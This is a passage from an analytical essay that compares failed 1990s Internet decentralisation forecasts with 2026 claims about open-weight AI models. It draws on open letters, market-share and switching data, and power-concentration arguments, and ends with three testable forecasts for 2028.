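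The companies' letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, appeared on 24 July. It asked the government to build a strong open ecosystem and avoid "premature restrictions" (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). It argued that open models strengthen competition and reduce dependence on a single provider, and that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. It also defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. About 25 companies and organisations signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

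Amodei replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and agreed that they strengthen competition. He disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

A second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed on 28 July. Its signatories were 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They feared that AI would soon automate AI research and that competition would keep any one company from slowing down.

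The two letters are about different things, although commentators have treated them as opposites. The first defends the release of models that companies can download and adapt, while the second is about how fast the most advanced models improve. Neither asked for a ban on open weights. OpenAI signed the first and its chief scientist signed the second, without contradiction. Scott (2026) argues in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* that the letters could together produce an arrangement in which AI is used throughout the economy and a few companies help write the rules for its most powerful versions.

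Some companies may have said different things in private than in public. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese competitors on national security grounds. They could have done this while opposing a ban on open models, because controls on chips and distillation would also hold those competitors back. An anonymous source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies proposed such a ban every three to five months, but the two companies' public statements contradict this.

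No ban followed. According to The Decoder, the administration backed off after an outcry from Silicon Valley and turned to making American models more competitive. American companies also had few good substitutes for the cheap Chinese models, and officials were preparing for a visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, in September. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the British and American AI institutes tested Kimi K3 and found it well behind other frontier models at hacking, which may also have eased concerns.

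In August the White House gave AI companies a framework for testing models before release. It asks developers of the most capable closed American models to submit them voluntarily. It excludes open models, although Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) says officials may include them later if their abilities increase sharply. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) points out that the framework left the question of Chinese models unresolved.

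The government never tried restriction, so this case can't count as a failure of it. The reported reasons for holding back were mostly commercial and political. One of Axios's sources expected slower measures, such as procurement rules and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. These could greatly reduce use of the models even if all existing copies remained.

### Misuse against concentration

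Tse and colleagues' voluntary framework, published in November 2026, is the most detailed attempt to say when a developer should publish a frontier model. It comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, which has an interest in the answer because it publishes open models.

The framework is based on where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do after modifying it, and how well society could withstand the harm. The danger from the first three has to stay within what society can absorb. A developer publishes a "green" model in full, restricts or stages the release of a "yellow" one, and suspends the release of a "red" one. An open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or close their accounts. Developers should also compare an open model with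 what is already available, because one that gives attackers no new abilities adds little risk, even if the tools they already have are dangerous.

That comparison can mislead if a developer makes it one release at a time, as Tse and colleagues recognise. If each of 20 models adds only a 2 percent chance of a serious attack, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33 percent

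although every release looked acceptable by itself.

The framework also recognises concerns about concentration, listing wider competition, local adaptation and influence for people outside the frontier laboratories among the benefits of openness. Access Now, the group that counts Internet shutdowns, makes a related case in *Openness in AI development* (Giandana Gigena, 2026). The paper uses existing projects to argue that openness can increase people's agency over AI, and presents it as a path to long-term independence. The June order illustrates what worries such writers, since a customer in Paris or Nairobi lost Fable 5 overnight because of an American decision that nobody outside the government and the company could read.

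Which of the two dangers is greater probably depends on the kind of misuse. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days, so giving many defenders a capable model may well make everyone safer. Biology may be different, since Amodei worries that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon, while defending people against it would take years. In that case, wide access would help the attacker much more. It therefore makes sense to restrict biological abilities more tightly than hacking, and to leave most other abilities unrestricted. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes letting any model into the American market if it passes safety tests. This would avoid protecting American companies from competition, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading a model that had failed the tests.

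### The same premises as in the 1990s

Barlow expected governments to lose control of a network that crossed their borders, and part of his reasoning applies to open models. Copies of a model's weights cost almost nothing to make and cross borders easily. No single government has authority over all the developers, so the US government could not have ordered the Chinese company Moonshot to keep its weights private. But the old reply to Barlow also applies. A government can put pressure on the companies within its reach, which now include cloud providers and chip makers as well as payment firms and telephone companies.

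In one respect, AI models are harder for governments to block than websites. A censor can block a foreign news site every day, so a reader who gets round the block today may fail tomorrow. But someone who gets a copy of a model once can keep using it without a connection.

In other ways AI is easier to restrict than the internet was. Only a few companies can train a frontier model, and they need data centres that are hard to hide, whereas millions of people could write something online that a government disliked. Running the largest models also takes expensive chips, while an ordinary computer was enough to read a forbidden page.

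Encryption is the best case for the 1990s forecast, but it is a poor match for AI in one respect. The encryption standard the US government adopted in 2001 still protects messages today, so people who had it never needed the government's permission for a better one. But few people would now choose the best open model of 2024 for difficult work, and anyone who wants a better one still depends on someone choosing to publish it.

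## Which reasoning errors recur, and where AI differs

The claim that nobody can restrict AI repeats some of Barlow's premises, and the claims about open and cheap models also resemble claims from the 1990s. This resemblance counts against the AI claims only if the old forecasts failed because of bad reasoning and the same reasoning would also fail for AI.

### Seven errors in five forecasts

The table compares seven errors across the four failed forecasts about the Internet. It also includes the hobbyists' forecast about small computers, which mostly came true, because an error that is just as common in successful forecasts does little to explain why others failed. "Disputed" means some leading forecasters avoided the error or the evidence for it is weak.

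| Error | Mass media | Governments | Middlemen | Open technology | Home computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading dispersal from openness at one layer | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Absent |
| Taking cheaper entry for cheaper competition | Present | Present | Present | Present | Absent |
| Omitting increasing returns | Present | Absent | Disputed | Present | Present |
| Missing the new gatekeepers | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present |
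| Generalising from early adopters | Present | Disputed | Disputed | Present | Disputed |
| Holding rivals and states fixed | Present | Present | Absent | Present | Disputed |
| Mixing advocacy with forecast | Disputed | Present | Disputed | Present | Present |

The only error that appears in all four failed forecasts and not in the successful one is assuming that when a field becomes cheaper to enter, it also becomes cheaper to compete in. Low costs helped people start a blog or a shop, but they also helped competitors, and cheap computers were as useful to the police as to dissidents. The hobbyists avoided this error because people can benefit from a computer without beating a rival, as an accountant does when using a spreadsheet.

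The hobbyists made other errors, but their forecast was mostly right. They were campaigners, they didn't consider increasing returns, and they didn't foresee Microsoft. People did gain independence from the computer department, which didn't require winning a market, but one company came to control the operating system, where increasing returns were strong.

Some of the "absent" marks need explaining. Gates and Malone based their forecasts about middlemen on the cost of coordination rather than on open protocols, and they expected middlemen to adapt. The forecast about governments hardly depended on increasing returns. People who expected MySpace or AOL to dominate treated rivals as fixed, just as the optimists did, so correcting this error can weaken a forecast of concentration as well as strengthen it.

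The marks also face the same objection as Pool's test, that whoever assigns them already knows how each case ended. Volokh foresaw new intermediaries but thought they would be weak, and a harsher judge would say he missed them. With only one success for comparison, the table is more useful for generating questions than for ranking the errors.

### The same errors in claims about AI

Supporters of open models can easily infer too much from openness at one layer. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, note that definitions of openness usually cover what people may do with a model, while wider effects are "assumed rather than ensured". *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that models from different developers may depend on the same cloud provider, chip supplier or distributor.

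Businesses' use of open models and the concentration of revenue increased together, which shows how much the choice of layer matters. According to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026), open models' share of business use rose from 11 to 19 percent in a year, but their share of spending on direct access to models was only 4 percent. Anthropic's share of that spending rose from 40 to 55 percent and OpenAI's from 27 to 31, while Google's fell from 21 to 9. Counting only those three firms, the concentration index rose from about 2,770 to 4,070, the equivalent of going from fewer than four equal firms to about two and a half.

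The difference between entry and competition is also large. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, analysed payments by American businesses that use the finance company Ramp. In October 2026, 56.8 percent of them paid for AI. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee per month, while the median among the top 1 percent of spenders was $10,200, or 625 times as much. The median firm has entered, but whether it can compete depends on how soon extra AI stops helping. If each side's chance of winning a contest is proportional to its spending, the heavy spender's advantage is 625 to one. If the chance is proportional to spending raised to the power 0.1, the advantage is less than two to one.

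These heavy spenders are early adopters and may not be typical of later ones. Kharazian describes them as largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Programmers can often test whether an AI's work is right, which is harder for a manager who wants advice on strategy. But customer support teams' share of the assigned spending rose from 0.8 to 13.3 percent between June and October, so the pattern may already be changing.

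Advocacy is harder to avoid, because many of the people with good data also have money at stake. Costa (2026) points out in *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* that two widely cited surveys of the business market come from Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, and Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI. He suggests comparing surveys with payment records and company disclosures, reporting the range, and saying which way each publisher's interests would push its estimate. The same approach could be applied to forecasts. Gates had a large stake in computer networks, but his hedge about middlemen was still sensible.

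### Schrape's three simplifications

In *Digital Technology and the Promise of Decentralization*, the sociologist Jan-Felix Schrape traces the same hopes over a longer period, from the *Whole Earth Catalog* to blockchains. From 1968, the catalog told readers in the American counterculture where to find tools and how to make things for themselves. Schrape finds three recurring simplifications, which he and Sascha Dickel had set out earlier in *The Logic of Digital Utopianism* (2017).

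Schrape calls one recurring error decontextualisation, separating a technology from its economic and social setting and treating it as a way around an old problem. In 2004 the engineer Adrian Bowyer started a project to build a 3D printer that could print its own parts, hoping to return control of production to ordinary people. But someone with a printer at home still has to buy materials, motors and chips, and a factory can make most goods more cheaply.

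Overgeneralisation means expecting everyone to behave like the first users. The few readers of the Whole Earth Catalog who tried to live by it found that self-sufficiency took a lot of technical skill, and its publisher, Stewart Brand, came to associate that life with "mind-numbing labor and loneliness". Detachment means forgetting that earlier hopes were disappointed and that professionals tend to take over what amateurs begin. In the 1970s, some German writers expected cable television and videotext to let citizens make programmes and take part in political decisions. Schrape thinks later Web enthusiasts ignored how those hopes had turned out.

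Decontextualisation covers several errors in the table, including relying on one open layer and omitting increasing returns. Overgeneralisation is the table's error about early adopters. Detachment partly matches the failure to see new gatekeepers, but it also includes ignoring past failures, which the table lacks. Schrape treats advocacy as a reason these visions survive. Even a false forecast can motivate volunteers, justify decisions, attract attention and give people a way to criticise the present.

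Schrape also notices that visionaries expect new structures to replace old ones and seldom consider that the new may be added to the old, as generally happened. For example, independent sellers did not replace large shops, and many now sell through one.

But his patterns are too broad to use as a test on their own. The hobbyists also generalised from people like themselves, and they were mostly right. A forecaster who is warned about "decontextualisation" still doesn't know which part of the context will matter, but might find out by calculating switching costs. Detachment fits current claims about AI only partly. Mozilla cites the browser wars and Zuckerberg cited Linux, so supporters of open models do remember the past, although they tend to remember the encouraging parts.

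### Differences that favour dispersal

Konstantinos Komaitis argues in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet* (2026) that the Internet is too hopeful a guide to AI, because its open protocols still give people a way out of the large platforms, while the leading AI systems are closed and centralised from the start. If an open network could not resist capture, he sees "virtually no chance" that a closed system will. But this repeats the one-layer error in the opposite direction. The Internet's history suggests that architecture determines less than people expected, which also weakens forecasts based on closed architecture. Several of AI's economic features are more favourable to decentralisation than the Internet's were.

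Network effects seem weaker for AI than for social networks. People joined Facebook because their friends were there, but a chatbot answers a question equally well if none of the user's friends use it. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) applies the theory of network effects to language models and warns that customers could get locked into an inferior one, though it predicts that rapid progress will prevent stable dominance. Some indirect effects probably exist, since developers write more tools for popular language models. But in Arthur's model, weaker effects make a market take longer to tip.

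The evidence so far is consistent with weak network effects. The Decoder reports that the lead on Epoch AI's capabilities index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, and Bogaart and colleagues report that the next longest lead was a little over three months. Business spending on language models has shifted too. Costa cites Menlo Ventures figures in which OpenAI's share fell from 50 to 27 percent between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12 to 40 percent.

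The best evidence on switching comes from Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. They followed every model version sold on OpenRouter, where a buyer can change models by editing one line of text. A leading version lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and 96 percent within a year, although its weights had not changed. Newer versions from competitors took about four-fifths of the lost share. In their model,

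rate of decline = buyers' sensitivity to capability × growth in rivals' capability

so a version loses share faster when its competitors improve faster or its buyers care more about quality. In programming, half of a version's share of use went in nine weeks. In role-play it took seven months, and in translation there was no decline, presumably because older models were already good enough.

A falling share doesn't have to mean falling income. The marketplace grew so quickly that the median leading version still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. Zhang and colleagues stress that the marketplace's buyers are unusually free to leave. The data also omit large companies with negotiated contracts.

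Large companies mostly add suppliers instead of replacing them. In a survey that Costa cites, 81 percent of very large firms used or were testing at least three families of models, but in another, only 11 percent of teams had changed provider in a year. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, found that applications commonly use several models at once. He took this as a sign that models differ enough for their developers to keep some power over prices. Having a second supplier still makes it easier to leave the first.

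But switching may become harder. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) reports that switching costs are rising and that they help the companies that won customers early. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) explains that a business adapts its prompts, safety rules and automated workflows to one model, and these may work less well with another. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) notes that software for routing requests between models reduces this problem, while tools built around one model's features make it worse.

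For individuals, the main obstacle to switching assistants could be memory. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that an assistant with years of someone's preferences and confidences will be hard to give up, and that a right to transfer those records would help. By Shapiro and Varian's rule, the company that owns the assistant could charge a premium roughly equal to what the user would lose by leaving.

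Several developers are also nearly equal, at least when people compare their answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks models by votes from Chatbot Arena, on a scale like that of chess ratings. The top four companies were within 25 points of one another in March 2026, compared with about 97 for the top four models a year earlier. If d is the difference between two ratings, the usual chess formula gives the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model:

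P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means its model would win about 53 percent of head-to-head votes, while a 97-point lead would have meant 64 percent. But sales are much less evenly split than votes. Google's model was only 9 points behind Anthropic's, yet Google's share of business spending was about a sixth of Anthropic's. Voters mostly judge single answers, while businesses pay for long tasks on which small differences add up.

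The last difference is that people can copy published weights, so hosting companies can compete to sell the same open model, which keeps its price low. If Menlo Ventures' shares of use and spending cover the same customers, those customers paid 5.6 times as much per unit of work on closed models as on open ones, and many still preferred to pay the higher price.

### Differences that favour concentration

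A small team could start a website for a few thousand dollars in 1995 or 2004, but developing frontier AI models takes billions, and the amount is growing. Bogaart and colleagues report that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

Easy switching adds to this cost. A company whose model loses 96 percent of its revenue share in a year has to keep producing new ones. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 75 to 86 cents of every dollar spent on new model versions only replaces value that older versions have lost. Rapid turnover therefore makes each leader insecure, but it also limits how many companies can afford to compete. On OpenRouter, the ten largest versions took 88 percent of paid revenue in a typical week, even though the versions in the top ten kept changing.

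AI might also speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows by itself. Large websites had a mild form of this advantage because they could run better experiments, but Google's engineers still had to write each new version of its search engine. Suppose one laboratory is four months ahead and its private models make its research 20 percent faster than its competitors'. It gains 2.4 months a year and is 16 months ahead after five years. The advantage disappears if competitors can buy equally good models or copy its discoveries, so much depends on how long the laboratory keeps its best models and methods private.

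The evidence on how much AI accelerates AI research is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable thing for a company to protect, and it suggests Anthropic thinks its methods could save a competitor months. METR also reports that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Tadepalli attributes less of the acceleration to AI than METR does, and more to growth in research compute. If he is right, money accounts for more of the advantage than METR's estimate suggests. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed too.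 Some expected full automation and rapid acceleration, while others saw the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software.

Laboratories could also choose to slow down. Kaplan describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that laboratories adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can monitor and understand their models well enough. The aim is safety, but if the leaders kept to such limits, their competitors would have time to catch up.

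The most serious difference is that AI could replace the people rulers depend on, which has no close parallel in the Internet cases. Rulers have always needed people to fight, collect taxes and run offices, and those people can refuse. In Egypt in 2011, the army's decision not to fire on the crowds probably mattered more than Facebook did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that automated armies could make coups easier, because coup leaders would not need soldiers' consent.

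Taxpayers have a similar kind of power. Suppose people's work produces 60 percent of a country's income, and machines and other property produce the rest. A general strike would cost the country at least that 60 percent. If AI reduced work's share to 10 percent, the same strike would cost about a sixth as much. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) compares such a country to a rentier state, which lives on income from something like oil and so has less reason to respond to its citizens. People might still vote, but the government would need little else from them.

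*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after people. It overstates the case by grouping Saudi Arabia and Oman with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. The Gulf states suggest a different danger, in which a rich government keeps its citizens comfortable while giving them little say. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, suggests that good institutions can survive this kind of wealth if they come first.

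Companies also depend on workers. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone video after thousands of its employees objected. A company that could replace most of its engineers with AI would have less reason to listen to them.

So far there is little sign of this in business spending data. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Stevens (2026) found that businesses' use of AI is steady through the working week, falls sharply at weekends, and isn't shifting towards weekends over time. Menlo Ventures reports that 55 percent of AI spending comes from new budgets rather than money previously set aside for software or staff. It also reports that AI agents now account for 80 percent of use on OpenRouter, which is compatible with Stevens's finding if people start the agents during office hours. But low weekend use doesn't rule out AI replacing many workers,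 because one supervisor running agents only on weekdays could do the work of ten people.

The evidence for the two sets of differences is uneven, because analysts can already measure customer switching and competition between developers, while the loss of workers' bargaining power is mostly a forecast. Workers could also lose that power even if developers compete strongly. Ten evenly matched developers would give customers plenty of choice, but wouldn't help citizens whose government no longer needed their work.

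### Four failures or one?

A forecaster who starts from past cases has to choose a reference class, the set of cases similar enough to the present one to learn a rate from. The four failed Internet forecasts look like an obvious choice. Suppose someone gives even odds to the idea that open technologies usually end with concentrated power, and thinks each failure twice as likely if that idea is true as if it is false. Each independent failure then doubles the odds:

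odds = 1 × 2⁴ = 16, and 16/17 ≈ 94 percent

But the four cases are hardly independent. They concern the same network over the same decades, and Google, Amazon and Apple appear in several of them. Gilder alone made forecasts about television, governments and blockchains. If the four are really one event, the odds double only once:

odds = 1 × 2 = 2, and 2/3 ≈ 67 percent

The true figure is probably in between. If the first failure doubles the odds and each of the others raises them by a fifth, the probability is about 78 percent.

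Adding the hobbyists makes the problem worse. If their success halves the odds, the estimate of a forecaster who counts four independent failures falls from 94 to 89 percent, while that of a forecaster who counts a single event falls from 67 to 50. More examples from the Internet would help very little. Forecasters would learn more from cases about electricity, radio or printing, provided they chose those cases without looking at the results first.

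### Three questions for 2028

A better test is to write new forecasts that can fail. "Open AI will democratise capability" is too vague to fail, because it doesn't specify who gains, at which layer, by what measure or compared with what. Even estimates of how many businesses use AI differ. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares a McKinsey survey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI, with Ramp's payment data, which gave 55.9 percent for September. McKinsey's respondents were in 97 countries, and over a third worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as covering "more than half of all businesses", but Ramp's data cover only its own customers.

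Three dated questions could replace the slogan:

1. How far behind closed models will the developers of open-weight models be in 2028? The layer is the model, and the measure is the average gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index over the year. The baseline is 8 points for early 2026, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

2. What share of business spending on direct access to models will Anthropic and OpenAI take in 2028? The layer is the market for models, and the measure is their combined share in Menlo Ventures' annual report. The baseline is 86 percent in 2026, up from 67 percent in 2025.

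3. How much more will the heaviest business users spend on AI than an ordinary firm in October 2028? The layer is the customer, and the measure is Ramp's monthly figure for spending per employee, comparing the median among the top 1 percent of firms with the median of all firms. The baseline is a ratio of 625.

On the first question, a gap of 12 points or more would count against the view that open models will spread frontier capability, and a gap of 4 or less would count against the view that the frontier will stay closed. A gap between those values would be weak evidence either way. The gap is in points rather than months because a four-month lag means a larger difference in capability when progress is faster.

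On the second, a combined share of 86 percent or more would count against the forecast of dispersal, and a share below 67 percent would count against the forecast of concentration. A share that low would support openness only if open models had also gained, say from 4 percent of spending to at least 8 percent. Otherwise the money might have gone to another closed developer such as SpaceXAI, whose share of Ramp's customers rose by 2.2 percentage points in October 2026. Because Menlo Ventures has a stake in Anthropic, both sides should name a second source in advance.

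On the third, a ratio above 1,250 would count against the claim that ordinary firms are catching up, and one below about 310 would count against the claim that they are falling further behind. Ramp records payments, so it misses firms that run free models on their own computers. Supporters of open models might reasonably ask for a survey of those firms as well, but they should ask before the results come in. Benkler and Carr discussed what counted only afterwards, and both claimed to have won.
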